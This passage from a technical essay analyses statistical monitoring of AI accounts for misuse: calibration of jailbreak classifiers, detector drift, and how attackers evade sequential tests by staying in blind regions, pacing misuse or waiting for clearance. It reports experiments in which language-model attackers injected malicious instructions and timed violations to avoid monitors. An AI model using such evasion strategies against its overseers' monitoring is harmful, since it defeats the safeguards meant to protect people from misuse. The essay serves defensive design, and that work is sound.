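| Per account, for life | 0.01% | 0.01% | 889 requests (15 months) | 1,564 requests (3.8 hours) |

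The risks are upper limits. With a per-request limit, the heavy user could get three or four false alarms a year. A daily limit removes that unfairness, but detecting a misusing heavy account then takes about 40 minutes longer, during which it sends about 14 more harmful requests. Heavy users produce evidence so quickly that a provider can require more of it before flagging them. A light user who sends one harmful request every ten days provides too little evidence for any of these rules.

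Ramdas offers a way to set a daily limit on false alarms without knowing an account's volume in advance. He generalizes e-detectors by replacing the number of requests with a "clock", which can count days, samples or any other measure of exposure. The ordinary Shiryaev-Roberts rule adds 1 to its total before multiplying by each request's likelihood ratio. If the provider adds that 1 only before an account's first request of the day, the chance of a false alarm is at most the expected number of active days divided by the threshold, however many requests the customer sends. But this version considers only the beginning of each day as a possible start of misuse, so it reacts more slowly when a thief takes over a busy account in the afternoon.

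## Miscalibrated scores, unusual users and changing classifiers

The tests so far assume that the classifier flags 1% of every benign account's requests. An account with a higher rate accumulates evidence of misuse faster than the benign model predicts, even if its owner does nothing wrong. The break-even flag rate is the rate at which the average step is zero. In the running example, a flag adds 1.374 and an unflagged request subtracts 0.0303, so the break-even rate is

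0.0303 / (1.374 + 0.0303) = 2.15%.

An honest microbiologist or penetration tester might get flags on 5% of requests. Their average step would be 0.05 × 1.374 − 0.95 × 0.0303 = +0.040, compared with +0.025 for the misusing account. CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8 would therefore raise an alarm on the honest user after about 346 requests, and on the misusing account after about 548.

False alarms become common well before the flag rate reaches break-even.

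| Benign account's true flag rate | Average step | Average requests before a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | −0.0162 | 100 million |
| 1.5% | −0.0092 | 280,000 |
| 2% | −0.0022 | 10,000 |
| 2.15% | 0 | 4,800 |
| 3% | +0.0119 | 1,000 |
| 5% | +0.0399 | 346 |

A flag rate of just under 1.4% uses up the whole margin between the guaranteed million requests and the true 100 million.

Collecting more data makes the error worse. After 1,000 requests, the tester's log-likelihood ratio averages 40, or odds of more than 10¹⁷ to one in favor of misuse. This happens because the test compares only two flag rates, 1% for benign accounts and 3.95% for misuse, and the tester's 5% fits the misuse rate far better. Raising the threshold to guarantee a billion requests before a false alarm, instead of a million, only delays the false alarm from request 346 to about request 519. E-processes don't solve the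 problem because they are valid only if a benign account's expected multiplier is at most one, and at a 5% flag rate it is 1.12.

If 1% of the provider's 100 million benign accounts are like the tester's, a million benign accounts will eventually set off alarms, compared with at most 10,000 misusing accounts.

### Overconfident classifiers

A false-flag rate measured on test prompts may not hold for real customers. In *Beyond AUROC*, Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested five jailbreak detectors on four open language models. They set each threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated collection of instructions, and then applied it to benign prompts that real people had sent to chatbots. MTK, a detector that compares a prompt's activations with those of known benign and malicious prompts, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of the real prompts in one dataset, depending on the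 language model. In a second dataset, 19 of the 20 combinations of detector and model flagged more than 5% of prompts.

The researchers used only 200 Dolly prompts to set each threshold, but they calculate that chance would rarely push the rate above about 9%. MTK's rates were 2.3 to 5.4 times the intended 5%, so the kind of prompt mattered more than the number. If a provider's 1% estimate were too low by even a factor of 2.3, its typical benign account would be above the break-even rate.

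Graded scores can also misrepresent the strength of the evidence. *Safety-Flag* (Yibo Hu, 2026) tested six general-purpose open models on judging about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, and found all six overconfident. Hu corrected them with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds by a constant fitted to labeled data. The best constants ranged from 2.7 to 9.0.

Suppose the right constant is 4 and a request has log-odds of 4, which is a 98% probability of misuse. Dividing by the constant gives corrected log-odds of 1, or 73%. Because half the test items were harmful, these log-odds are also log-likelihood ratios. With the running example's misuse fraction of 5%, the uncorrected score adds 1.30 to an account's total, while the corrected score adds only 0.08. It therefore takes about sixteen such requests to add as much evidence as the provider thought one added.

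The models in this test are small and fairly old, and Hu found that classifiers built for moderation were better calibrated on average. *Safety Reconstructed* (Lek, Mălan and colleagues, 2026) reports further progress with LLaDA-Guard, a classifier that estimates how probable a text is if it is unsafe and how probable it is if it is safe. Its score is the difference between the two log-probabilities, so it is already an estimated log-likelihood ratio for the request. Its expected calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy, was 0.0875 across several benchmarks, compared with 0.1384 for Qwen3Guard, a strong conventional classifier. This is a useful improvement, but an average gap of almost nine percentage points is still large when a provider adds up hundreds of scores.

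A low overall calibration error can also hide a high error on attacks. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) studied detectors of prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions to the model in a document or web page. One version of Meta's Prompt-Guard-2 had a calibration error of 0.062 on attacks and benign documents together, but 0.907 on the attacks alone. The detectors scored the attacks they missed as almost certainly benign.

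Such confident misses would do serious harm if the provider simply added up request-level evidence. With a classifier trained on equal numbers of attacks and benign requests, a missed attack scoring 0.001 would subtract 6.9 from the account's total and cancel out a detected attack scoring 0.999. Under the account-level formula, no request can subtract more than 0.051, so a confident miss does little harm beyond the loss of the evidence that detecting the attack would have added. Overconfidence therefore mostly causes false alarms at the account level.

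### Users whose ordinary work draws flags

Even if scores were perfectly calibrated across all traffic, the benign model would still be wrong for some accounts. If 1% of customers have a false-flag rate of 5% and everyone else has a rate of 0.96%, the overall rate is 1.00%, as the provider assumed. The tester still sets off an alarm because their own rate is 5%.

Security work is the clearest example. Anthropic planned to block penetration testing and exploit development in Fable 5 until it had better ways to ensure that only legitimate users had access. The model's safety margin also covers some lower-risk tasks, such as scanning publicly accessible systems. A wide margin causes a few more false flags for most customers and many more for people who work close to the boundary.

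Accounts that only sometimes ask about security can also have this problem. Kramár and colleagues found that their Gemini probe had false-positive rates of 0.7% on ordinary coding prompts and 6.71% on benign security questions. At those rates, a programmer would exceed the running example's break-even rate if about a quarter of their requests were benign security questions.

### Ten copies of one false flag

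Suppose a benign customer runs a script that inserts different names into the same template, and the classifier flags the template. Ten requests produce ten flags, which add 13.7 to the account's total, as if a misusing account were about 925,000 times as likely as a benign one to produce them. The next flag sets off an alarm. But if the first flag made the other nine certain for either kind of account, the ten flags together have a likelihood ratio of only 3.95 and should add 1.374.

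Retries cause the same problem, as do long conversations if the classifier rereads the whole history every turn. PiunikaWeb (2026), a technology news site, reported that when something in security researchers' conversations with Claude triggered the safeguards, even simple follow-up messages could be blocked, and the researchers had to start again. If a provider counted each block separately, one such passage near the start of a 30-turn conversation could produce more than 20 flags.

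Correlated flags cause false alarms even when the overall flag rate is right. Suppose the classifier flags exactly 1% of a benign account's requests, but the flags come in bursts of five. The average step is still −0.0162, but three bursts within about 220 requests set off an alarm, and the average run length falls from 100 million requests to roughly 7,500.

Grouping near-identical requests and counting each group once protects the customer with the script, but it also discards evidence about attackers, who often retry. Suppose the misusing account in the running example sends each harmful request five times, and all five copies get the same score. After grouping, its flag rate falls from 3.95% to about 1.6%, which is below break-even.

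A better fix is to count only the evidence each repeated flag adds to the earlier ones, as in Lai's version of CUSUM. The provider could also treat repeated rewording of a blocked request as a separate kind of evidence. It would need to measure how often benign users do this, since they also reword requests after a mistaken block.

### Recalibrating on live traffic

Setting the threshold on real users' prompts brings the false-flag rate back down, but the classifier then catches less misuse. Tehabsim and colleagues measured this drop in detection for a linear probe. The table compares thresholds set to flag 5% of benign prompts from Dolly with thresholds set to flag 5% of real users' benign prompts.

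| Language model | Real benign prompts flagged, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, Dolly threshold | Attacks caught, real-user threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 19.8% | 95.4% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3 | 12.4% | 88.0% | 68.3% |
| Mistral | 16.6% | 76.5% | 50.6% |
| Vicuna | 16.4% | 76.5% | 40.3% |

The classifier could never reach the higher catch rates at a false-flag rate of 5%, so recalibration mainly shows its actual performance. When false flags were limited to 1%, no detector that uses the model's internal signals caught more than 41.6% of attacks on average.

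If recalibration reduced the running example's catch rate from 60% to 44%, about the same proportional drop as for Llama 2, detecting the misusing account would take about 930 requests instead of 548.

A detector with a reasonable average catch rate can also miss most attacks of one kind. With a threshold set on real traffic, MTK caught 57% of attacks on Llama 2 on average, but only 11.4% of one family. Lowering the threshold slightly caught all of that family and raised the false-flag rate from 5.4% to 7.6%. A small calibration error can therefore greatly affect detection, depending on which attack a customer uses.

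Live traffic also contains misuse that nobody has labeled. This has little effect on a threshold set for a false-flag rate of 1%, but it can badly miscalibrate a much stricter one. If one request in 1,000 is misuse, and misuse gets the highest scores, a threshold that flags the top 0.05% of requests will flag only misuse. The provider would mistake those true flags for false ones and could raise the threshold further. The provider needs people to label a sample of high-scoring requests before it treats them as benign.

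### Baselines for professions and for single accounts

A provider can use a different benign model for customers whose work resembles misuse. Through its *Cyber Verification Program*, Anthropic already relaxes its blocking classifiers for security professionals who prove their identity and describe their work. The program has three levels of access. The first allows malware analysis and the second allows authorized penetration testing, but individuals can apply only for the first. The program requires data retention by default so that Anthropic can monitor for misuse, and Anthropic can later withdraw access. A provider could use the same verification to choose the benign model for each account.

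In the running example, setting the benign flag rate to 5% for verified testers fixes the false alarms but makes misuse much harder to detect. A tester who turns to misuse for 5% of requests has a flag rate of 7.75%, only about one and a half times the benign rate. The average step is +0.0069, so detection takes about 2,000 requests. About 100 of those are misuse, compared with about 27 misuse requests before an ordinary customer is detected.

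A verified account is also more valuable to a thief, and approval may allow more than the provider intended. In *I'm Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*, Helton describes getting approval for dual-use security work on the condition that ransomware remained forbidden, then finding the remaining controls to be "more of a suggestion". This is one person's experience, but it is a reason to monitor verified accounts differently instead of exempting them.

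Learning a baseline from each account's own history seems to avoid the need to know each customer's profession, and it would work well for an unusual but consistent customer. But if the customer was already misusing the service during the learning period, that misuse becomes part of what counts as normal for the account.

A baseline that keeps updating can also hide misuse that increases slowly. Suppose the baseline is the account's flag rate over the last 1,000 requests, and the true flag rate rises steadily from 1% to 3.95% over 10,000 requests. On average, the baseline never lags the true rate by more than about 0.15 percentage points. In the running example, evidence starts to grow only when the flag rate is 1.15 points above the benign rate, so the account's behavior would always appear almost normal in the test.

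To prevent this, the provider can base the benign model mainly on comparable customers and limit how far an account's own history can move it. A larger change would require a reviewer's approval. Customers who change jobs may then get false alarms until someone reviews their accounts.

### Allowing for a range of benign flag rates

A provider that can't identify a customer's profession can design the test for whichever of the benign accounts it wants to protect looks most like misuse. Statisticians call the benign and misuse models that are hardest to tell apart the least favorable distributions. Unnikrishnan, Veeravalli and Meyn (2009), in *Minimax Robust Quickest Change Detection*, prove that, under certain conditions, a rule designed for this pair has the best possible worst-case performance over all the models considered.

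For flags, the pair is simply the highest flag rate the provider accepts as benign and the lowest it wants to detect as misuse. If CUSUM uses 2% as the benign rate, its guarantee also covers every account with a lower rate. *Non-Parametric Quickest Mean Change Detection* (2021) notes that the optimality can hold when the distributions change over time, provided they stay within the allowed range. A customer whose benign rate varies between 0.5% and 2% would therefore be covered.

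Protecting more customers makes detection slower. The table shows how much slower for the misusing account, with a guaranteed run length of a million requests.

| Highest benign flag rate allowed | Misusing account's average step | Requests to detect it |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | +0.0252 | 548 |
| 1.5% | +0.0141 | 980 |
| 2% | +0.0076 | 1,800 |
| 3% | +0.0014 | 9,800 |
| 5% | None possible | Never reliably |

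No threshold can fix the last row, because an honest tester with a flag rate of 5% looks more suspicious than a misusing account with a rate of 3.95%. To tell them apart, the provider needs different evidence, such as the content of the requests or proof that the tester has permission to attack the system.

### Capped likelihood ratios

A range of flag rates protects customers who often get moderate scores. A different problem is the occasional extreme score, perhaps because a benign request contains a string of characters that the classifier has learned to associate with attacks. In 1965, Peter Huber proposed limiting how much any one observation can count. *Huber-robust likelihood ratio tests for composite nulls and alternatives* (2024) gives the capped ratio as

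max {c′, min {c″, likelihood ratio}},

where c′ and c″ are the lower and upper limits. Without them, a single ratio close to zero or infinity can ruin a sequential test.

Suppose the classifier judges a request to be 10,000 times as likely under misuse as under benign use. With a misuse fraction of 5%, each such request adds 6.2 to an account's total, so three are enough to pass an alarm threshold of 13.8. If the provider caps the account-level ratio at 5, each adds only 1.6, and an alarm takes nine. The cap protects against a few badly wrong scores, but it also delays the response to blatant misuse. A separate rule for the most serious requests, such as immediate human review, can avoid that delay.

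The limits have to match the contamination the provider expects, which is the share of benign requests that could have any score at all. *Beyond least-favorable distribution pairs* (2026) describes capped tests that stay valid even when the contamination depends on earlier observations.

For flags, this approach means allowing a wider range of benign rates. If 1% of benign requests could have any score, the classifier would at worst flag all of them, raising the benign flag rate from 1% to 1.99%. Protecting against this takes about 1,800 requests, as in the 2% row of the table. A cap alone would not help the tester, because a flag never adds more than 1.374.

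### Conformal p-values

A provider can also avoid assuming any particular distribution of benign scores. It collects scores from n benign requests, called the calibration set, and compares each new score with them. The conformal p-value is

(1 + number of calibration scores at least as high) / (n + 1).

If 99 of 9,999 calibration scores are at least as high as the new one, the p-value is 0.01. For a new benign request from the same population, the chance of a p-value of 0.01 or lower is at most 1%, whatever the distribution of scores. An overconfident classifier does not affect this bound, because the calculation uses only the order of the scores.

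Qian, Cui and colleagues (2026) point out in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* that the guarantee covers a single request but not repeated checks, because all the p-values depend on the same calibration set. If that set happens to contain unusually low scores, every later request looks too suspicious. They tested a correction that adjusts the p-values for this uncertainty before feeding them into a Shiryaev-Roberts rule. It reduced false alarms from eight to zero in 1,835 test streams, but also lowered the detection rate from 72.0% to 64.8%.

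Conformal p-values also can't make different customers comparable. A microbiologist's requests will still look unusual next to a calibration set of ordinary coding questions. To detect attacks, Qian and colleagues compute separate p-values for each known source of prompts and raise an alarm only if none explains the recent prompts. A provider could do the same with groups of benign customers, such as programmers, biologists and security testers. An account would look suspicious only if it fitted none of these groups, although misuse that closely resembled one group's ordinary work would be hard to detect.

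Persist-3, the main detector in Qian and colleagues' paper, averages evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm when the average is high three times in a row. Because the windows overlap, the 30 terms in the three averages come from only 12 prompts, most of which are counted three times. Qian and colleagues calculate that the 30 terms are worth only about 11 independent ones, so three high averages in a row are much weaker confirmation than high averages from three separate batches would be.

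### When the provider changes the classifier

Anthropic warns that its classifiers may change in response to feedback and experience. An update can make every account's calibration wrong on the same day. Suppose customers send a billion requests a day. If an update raises the false-flag rate from 1% to 1.5%, false alarms from the running example's CUSUM rise from about ten a day to about 3,500. At a 2% false-flag rate, they rise to about 100,000 a day.

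An improved classifier also needs a new benign model. Suppose an update reduces the false-flag rate from 1% to 0.15%, while the catch rate stays at 60%. With the old evidence values, detecting the misusing account takes about 1,000 requests instead of 548, because the account now gets fewer false flags. With recalculated values, each flag adds 3.04 instead of 1.374, and detection takes about 210 requests.

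The provider should therefore store the classifier's version and threshold with every score. It can then use the benign and misuse models for that version to convert each score to a log-likelihood ratio. Properly calibrated ratios are comparable across versions, unlike raw scores, so the account's total can continue through the update. Resetting every account to zero would be simpler but would discard evidence. A misusing account that sends 50 requests a day takes about 11 days to reach the threshold, so weekly resets would often let it escape detection.

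The provider can calibrate a new version of the classifier before using it by replaying stored traffic through both the old and new versions. Estimating a false-flag rate of 1% to within 0.1 percentage points requires about 38,000 independent benign requests. The provider needs a sample of similar size for each important group of customers, because an update can double the rate for biologists while leaving the overall rate unchanged. Replay cannot perfectly predict future traffic, since customers may react differently once the new classifier blocks different requests.

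After the update, the combined flag rate of all accounts gives an early warning of calibration errors. One account turning to misuse would have no visible effect on this rate. With a billion independent requests a day and a flag rate of 1%, the daily total would normally vary by only about 3,000 flags, while a rise to 1.01% would add 100,000. Real flags bunch together, so the total varies more than this, but even a small classifier change should stand out.

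The overall flag rate can also change because customers send different requests, for example when a popular app starts using a new template. Replaying the same stored requests through the classifier every day helps to distinguish this from a change in the classifier.

| What changed | Scores on the same stored requests | Flag rate across all accounts | Flag rate of a particular account |
|---|---|---|---|
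| The classifier | Change | Usually changes | May change |
| Many customers' requests | Stay the same | Usually changes | May change |
| One customer's behavior | Stay the same | No visible change | May change |

Correcting automatically for every rise in the overall flag rate would be risky, because a new jailbreak that spreads quickly could raise many accounts' rates together, and the correction would treat the attack as normal traffic. If the stored requests still get the same scores, someone should review the new flags before changing the benign model.

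### When attackers change their methods

New attacks can lower the classifier's catch rate without any change by the provider. In the running example, if the classifier catches less than about 24% of misuse, the misusing account's flag rate falls below break-even and the test fails, even if the owner misuses the model as often as before.

In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of drift with 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 benign requests dated from February to December 2023. They trained a detector on the first month and left it unchanged. Over the next nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%.

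They then retrained the detector every week on its own labels. At a false-flag rate of 0.1%, the retrained detector caught 99.7% of jailbreaks over the whole period, compared with 95.8% for the unchanged one. Retraining on human labels did no better. The method worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for the detector to detect most new ones and learn from them.

But self-training needed a good initial detector. With only one week of human-labeled data, the self-trained detector caught 97.5% of jailbreaks at a false-flag rate of 1%, slightly fewer than the 98.0% caught without retraining. A detector that mislabels a new attack as benign will then train on that wrong label.

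Sudden changes were much more damaging. The self-trained detector caught 9% of prompts from AutoDAN and 12% from GCG, two automated attack methods that were absent from its training data. Both are well below the 24% needed in the running example. An account using either method would, on average, look less suspicious with every request, even with the same misuse fraction.

Piet and colleagues also built a monitor that detects jailbreaks by their effect rather than their wording. When a model gives a harmful answer, the monitor separates the suspected jailbreak from the harmful question and tries it with ten other harmful questions. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it classifies the prompt as a jailbreak. It caught 40% of all AutoDAN prompts and 59% of GCG prompts. Its false-flag rate of 1% is too high for many uses, but the monitor could supply new examples for people to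 check and add to the training data.

The slow drift in this study may not be typical of attacks today. The data are from 2023 and cover only single prompts with reusable jailbreaks. The researchers created most of the attack samples from 76 jailbreaks on a public website, chosen by user votes. Repeated use of the same jailbreaks makes self-training easier, and the study assumes that attackers do not adapt to the detector.

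Qian and colleagues look for new attack methods directly. Their detectors read a stream of attack prompts and test whether any known method explains them. In each experiment, they hid one of 11 attack methods from the detector and switched to it halfway through a stream of 1,000 prompts. Persist-3 detected the new method in 45.8% of streams. The corrected Shiryaev-Roberts rule, which uses the whole history, detected it in 64.8%. When they limited that rule to the last ten prompts, its detection rate fell to 37.7%, so accumulating weak evidence helped.

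New methods that produced activations similar to those of a known method were the hardest to detect. In a separate test with shorter streams, adding the Shiryaev-Roberts rule to MTK raised the share of successful attacks blocked from 39.7% to 49.7%, because the rule sent every later prompt in a stream for stricter review after an alarm.

These streams contain only attacks, whereas 95% of the misusing account's requests are ordinary. A provider could instead pool suspicious requests from many accounts and use the detector to check whether a new method is spreading. The provider would first have to find those requests, and a classifier that misses nearly all prompts from the new method would put very few of them in the pool.

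## Attackers who keep their misuse rate low

The running example assumes that 5% of a misusing account's requests are misuse, but a user who fears detection can choose a lower fraction. This section calculates how many harmful requests such a user can send before an alarm.

### The blind region

A test designed for one misuse fraction can miss lower ones. In the running example, each percentage point of misuse adds 0.59 points to the flag rate, so the break-even flag rate of 2.15% corresponds to a misuse fraction of just under 2%. Below that, the average step is negative. I call this range the test's blind region. Like benign accounts, accounts in this region set off alarms only occasionally, when their flags happen to cluster.

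A provider can shrink the blind region by designing the test for a lower fraction of misuse. If the test assumes 1% misuse instead of 5%, a flag adds 0.464, an unflagged request subtracts 0.0060, and the blind region covers only fractions below about 0.46%. The table compares the two tests, both run as CUSUM with a threshold of 13.8.

| Account's actual misuse fraction | Test assuming 5%: requests before an alarm | Misuse among them | Test assuming 1%: requests before an alarm | Misuse among them |
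|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 548 | 27 | 1,100 | 55 |
| 2% | 4,400 | 88 | 3,200 | 65 |
| 1% | 130,000 | 1,300 | 9,300 | 93 |
| 0.4% | 4.5 million | 18,000 | 145,000 | 580 |

The test that assumes 1% takes twice as long to detect the 5% account, but it limits the 1% account to 93 harmful requests before detection instead of 1,300. A mixture of the two tests keeps most of both benefits, detecting the 5% account after about 576 requests and the 1% account after about 9,700.

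Even a test designed for an account's exact misuse fraction m is slow when m is small. The average step is then roughly 17.6m², so halving m makes detection take about four times as many requests. Half as large a share of those requests is harmful, so the account sends about twice as many harmful requests before the alarm.

A cumulative test can also miss attacks that score below typical benign activity. Corll (2026), in *Amplify, Don't Create*, tested a CUSUM that adds up how far each score exceeds the median benign score. Corll used recorded sessions of tool-using agents and inserted either four malicious instructions or harmless text. When the agents were working with code repositories, the malicious instructions raised the peak CUSUM total by a median of 0.042, compared with 0.015 for the harmless text. In a wider set of tasks, the malicious instructions had a median score of 0.410, below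 the benign median of 0.4285, and added nothing to the peak. These results come from only four attacks in the first setting and three in the second, but the second result follows from how the CUSUM is calculated. Scores below the benign median cannot raise the total, so more instructions with the same scores would not have raised the peak.

### The most a slow attacker can gain

Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2025), in *Quickest Change Detection in Continuous-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, calculate how much damage an attacker can do before CUSUM detects them. Their attacker knows the required average run length and picks a constant rate of misbehavior based on that length. The detector has the advantage of knowing the rate exactly. Damage is the rate multiplied by the expected detection delay.

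If an attacker's misuse rate is fixed, the detection delay grows only with the logarithm of the run length (the average time between false alarms). But an attacker who lowers the rate as the run length increases can do damage proportional to the square root of the run length, which grows much faster. At still lower rates, the attacker lasts longer but does less total damage, because the delay can't exceed the run length.

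For the running example's classifier and a true average run length of a million requests, their formulas give a maximum of about 130 harmful requests before detection, compared with about 18 for the 5% account. But the slower attacker needs about 230,000 requests to send those 130, which would take nearly 13 years at 50 requests a day. Raising the run length to 100 million makes false alarms rarer, but it also raises the maximum to about 1,300, while the 5% account's total rises only to about 27.

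The 2025 analysis treats the data as a continuous signal. In *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary*, Ramtin, Nain and Towsley (2026) extend the theory to discrete observations, which are closer to an account's requests. They call an attacker covert if the detection delay grows in proportion to the run length. CUSUM is still the optimal rule against such an attacker, but it raises an alarm only a constant factor sooner than it would raise a false one. In the example with 130 harmful requests, that factor is about four.

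### Waiting until monitoring stops

An attacker doesn't need to pace themselves if the provider eventually stops watching. Singh's theorem that no test can prevent this if clearance is permanent also shows how much harm the attacker can do. The attacker behaves exactly like a benign user until the test clears them, and then begins. If S₀ is the time at which the test would clear a benign user, n is the total number of trials, and v is the chance of a harmful event in each trial once the attack begins, the expected number of harmful events after clearance is

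v × E[max(0, n − S₀)].

The proof compares the attacker with a benign user who produces the same observations up to clearance. The test receives the same observations from both, so it clears them at the same moment, even if it is adaptive or randomized. Each of the attacker's later trials causes harm with probability v.

Delaying clearance does not solve the problem if a long unmonitored period still follows. Suppose the test clears a benign user with probability at least c and then allows H unmonitored trials. If benign users cause events at rate p, the attacker can cause at least H(v − p)c more events than a benign user. The SPRT in the running example eventually clears 99.99% of benign accounts. If the provider then ignored an account for 10,000 requests, an attacker who waited for clearance could send about 500 harmful requests at a misuse fraction of 5%, and more at a higher fraction.

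The theorem assumes that the attacker knows when clearance happens, but keeping the timing secret may not be enough. Singh tested this with banking tasks in AgentDojo, a simulated environment for tool-using agents. The attacker was a language model that decided before each task whether to insert malicious instructions. It received hints, correct 80% of the time, about whether the assessment was still running. On average, it put the probability that the assessment was over at 0.07 during the assessment and 0.74 afterward. It caused 2.07 violations per run after clearance, compared with 1.41 when the hints were random. However, some outcomes were missing, and under the least favorable assumption about them, the difference could be zero.

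### A limit that holds for every attack schedule

The provider can avoid the dormancy problem by running the test indefinitely. Singh proves that a suitable mixture then limits the total number of harmful events, however the attacker spreads them out.

The test covers H tasks, each of which either produces a harmful event or doesn't. The provider chooses a reference rate p₀ that benign users should not exceed, and H alternative rates evenly spaced between p₀ and 1. After t tasks with K events, the likelihood ratio for an alternative rate r is

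(r / p₀)^K × [(1 − r) / (1 − p₀)]^(t − K).

The test averages these H ratios and permanently stops the user if the average reaches 1/a. The average is an e-process, so a benign user has at most a probability a of being stopped. For every possible sequence of events with H at least 8, the number of events above the reference rate satisfies

K − p₀t ≤ √(½H[log (H/a) + ε]) + 1, where ε = (1 − p₀) / (4p₀).

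The excess therefore grows roughly with the square root of H log H, so the excess per task approaches zero as H increases.

To see why, consider any moment before an alarm. The average of the H ratios is below 1/a, so each ratio is below H/a. Let x = K/t be the observed event rate, and define

D(x, y) = x log (x/y) + (1 − x) log [(1 − x) / (1 − y)],

which measures how badly a rate y fits an observed rate x. The log-likelihood ratio for r is then exactly t[D(x, p₀) − D(x, r)]. Some alternative lies so close to x that tD(x, r) is at most ε (Singh treats rates very close to p₀ or 1 separately), so

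tD(x, p₀) < log (H/a) + ε.

Pinsker's inequality gives D(x, p₀) ≥ 2(x − p₀)². Substituting this and solving for the excess, t(x − p₀), gives the square root. The final +1 allows for the event that sets off the alarm.

The proof only counts events and assumes nothing about how the attacker chooses when to act, so the limit holds even if the attacker knows the rule and sees the current total before every decision.

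A test with a single alternative puts no such limit on the expected excess. An attacker who keeps a constant rate in the test's blind region has a substantial chance of never setting off an alarm, so the expected excess grows in proportion to H. In one of Singh's settings, the reference rate is 22.5% and the single alternative is 88%, which makes the test blind to any rate below about 58%. Over 100 tasks, the best possible attacker causes 35.2 excess events against that test and 13.7 against the mixture.

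### The experiment with tool-using agents

Singh also ran the monitors live on the AgentDojo banking tasks. An event was an unauthorized transfer or password change, and Singh checked the simulated account after each task to verify it. The attacker, again a language model, had access to the rule, the current total and all earlier outcomes. Both monitors used a reference rate of 5% and a false-alarm limit of 5%, and the single alternative was 50%. Each condition had 48 runs of up to 24 tasks.

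| Monitor | Runs stopped | Violations per run | Tasks carried out per run | Violations per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 of 48 | 12.00 | 24.00 | 0.50 |
| Single alternative | 38 of 48 | 4.71 | 16.69 | 0.28 |
| Mixture | 45 of 48 | 3.81 | 12.21 | 0.31 |

The mixture reduced violations by 68%, but it halved the number of tasks carried out. Its advantage over the single alternative came from stopping runs earlier, since its violation rate per task was slightly higher. Stopping early is fine if every stopped run belongs to an attacker, but if an attacker has taken over an honest customer's agent, the customer loses the remaining tasks too.

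A better attacker would probably narrow the difference between the monitors. Singh calculated that the best strategy would average 5.62 violations against the mixture and 5.92 against the single alternative. The language model caused fewer violations than that against both.

Neither monitor raised an alarm in 48 runs without attacks. This is weak evidence for the false-alarm guarantee, because the agents caused no violations in those runs, while the monitors allowed for a violation rate of 5%. Even with harder benign runs, 48 would be too few to show that the false-alarm rate is much below 6%.

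### When the events are noisy flags

In this experiment the monitor had a record of whether each task caused a violation, but a provider usually has only flags. The mixture rule still works on flags, but its limit then applies to flags instead of harmful requests.

The running example uses a reference flag rate of 1% and a false-alarm limit of one in 10,000. Over 10,000 requests, Singh's formula allows up to 466 flags above the expected 100. The formula is loose when events are rare, and solving the inequality for D directly lowers the limit to about 67 extra flags. Each misuse request adds an average of 0.59 flags, so an account can send about 113 harmful requests on average. Over a million requests, it can send about 1,160.

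A plain likelihood ratio test designed for 5% misuse does much worse than the mixture over long periods. An account at 1% misuse has at most about a 2% chance of ever setting off the test's alarm, so it would send nearly 10,000 harmful requests in a million. But over 10,000 requests it would send about 100, roughly what the mixture allows.

These limits depend on the classifier's catch rate. If the attacker uses a method that the classifier flags only 6% of the time, each misuse request adds 0.05 flags, and the limit over 10,000 requests rises from 113 harmful requests to about 1,340.

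Protecting unusual customers also lets an attacker send more harmful requests. With a reference rate of 2%, a user whose ordinary requests have a flag rate of 1% can accumulate 100 extra flags before exceeding the reference. The mixture then allows about 320 harmful requests instead of 113. The false-alarm guarantee would also require a way to handle repeated flags on the same text.

### Lessons from industrial control

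Engineers have long studied slow attackers because someone who falsifies a factory's sensor readings can damage equipment gradually. The factory's detector compares each reading with a prediction and raises an alarm if the differences are too large. Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues proposed, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, judging such detectors by the most damage an attacker can do without an alarm, plotted against the average time between false alarms. A detector is better if it allows less undetected damage at the same false-alarm rate. A provider could plot the same curve for accounts, counting harmful requests as the damage. The curve would be more informative than the detection delay at a single misuse fraction.

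*A Comparison of Stealthy Sensor Attacks on Control Systems* (2017) distinguishes zero-alarm attacks, which never trigger the detector, from hidden attacks, which trigger it at exactly its normal false-alarm rate. Hidden attacks can be far worse because, according to *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017), they can push a system arbitrarily far from its proper state unless there is some additional means of detection. For a provider, this additional detection could be a reviewer who reads the account's requests after an alarm. An attacker can hide among false alarms only if reviewers routinely dismiss alarms without looking closely.

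The worst case also assumes a very well-informed attacker. *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks* (2017) notes that an attacker who wants to stay just below a CUSUM threshold must know the total right before the attack, and reconstructing it would require every observation since the detector started. A model's users know their own requests but usually not the scores. In the running example, however, the total depends only on which requests were flagged, so users who know the rule can calculate it if the provider notifies them of every flag.

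Attackers can also pace their misuse by stopping and restarting. CUSUM assumes that misuse continues once it starts, and *Real-Time Detection of Hybrid and Stealthy Cyber-Attacks in Smart Grid* (2018) notes that intermittent attacks can therefore increase its detection delay.

### What slowing an attacker achieves

Safeguards still partly constrain an attacker who avoids detection by sending fewer harmful requests, because the delay may make the project not worth pursuing. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) includes this delay in a risk estimate. Hired testers try to get around the safeguards, and the developer records how long it takes them to get answers to a given number of harmful requests. If a misuser would need time T for a project with an unprotected model, and evading the safeguards adds time E, the misuser needs T + E to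 have the same chance of success. The developer combines this with an estimate of how long misusers are willing to keep trying.

The testers keep their accounts, but the developer adds a time penalty to the calculation whenever the system would have banned them. A separate team estimates the penalty by measuring how hard it is to get a new account.

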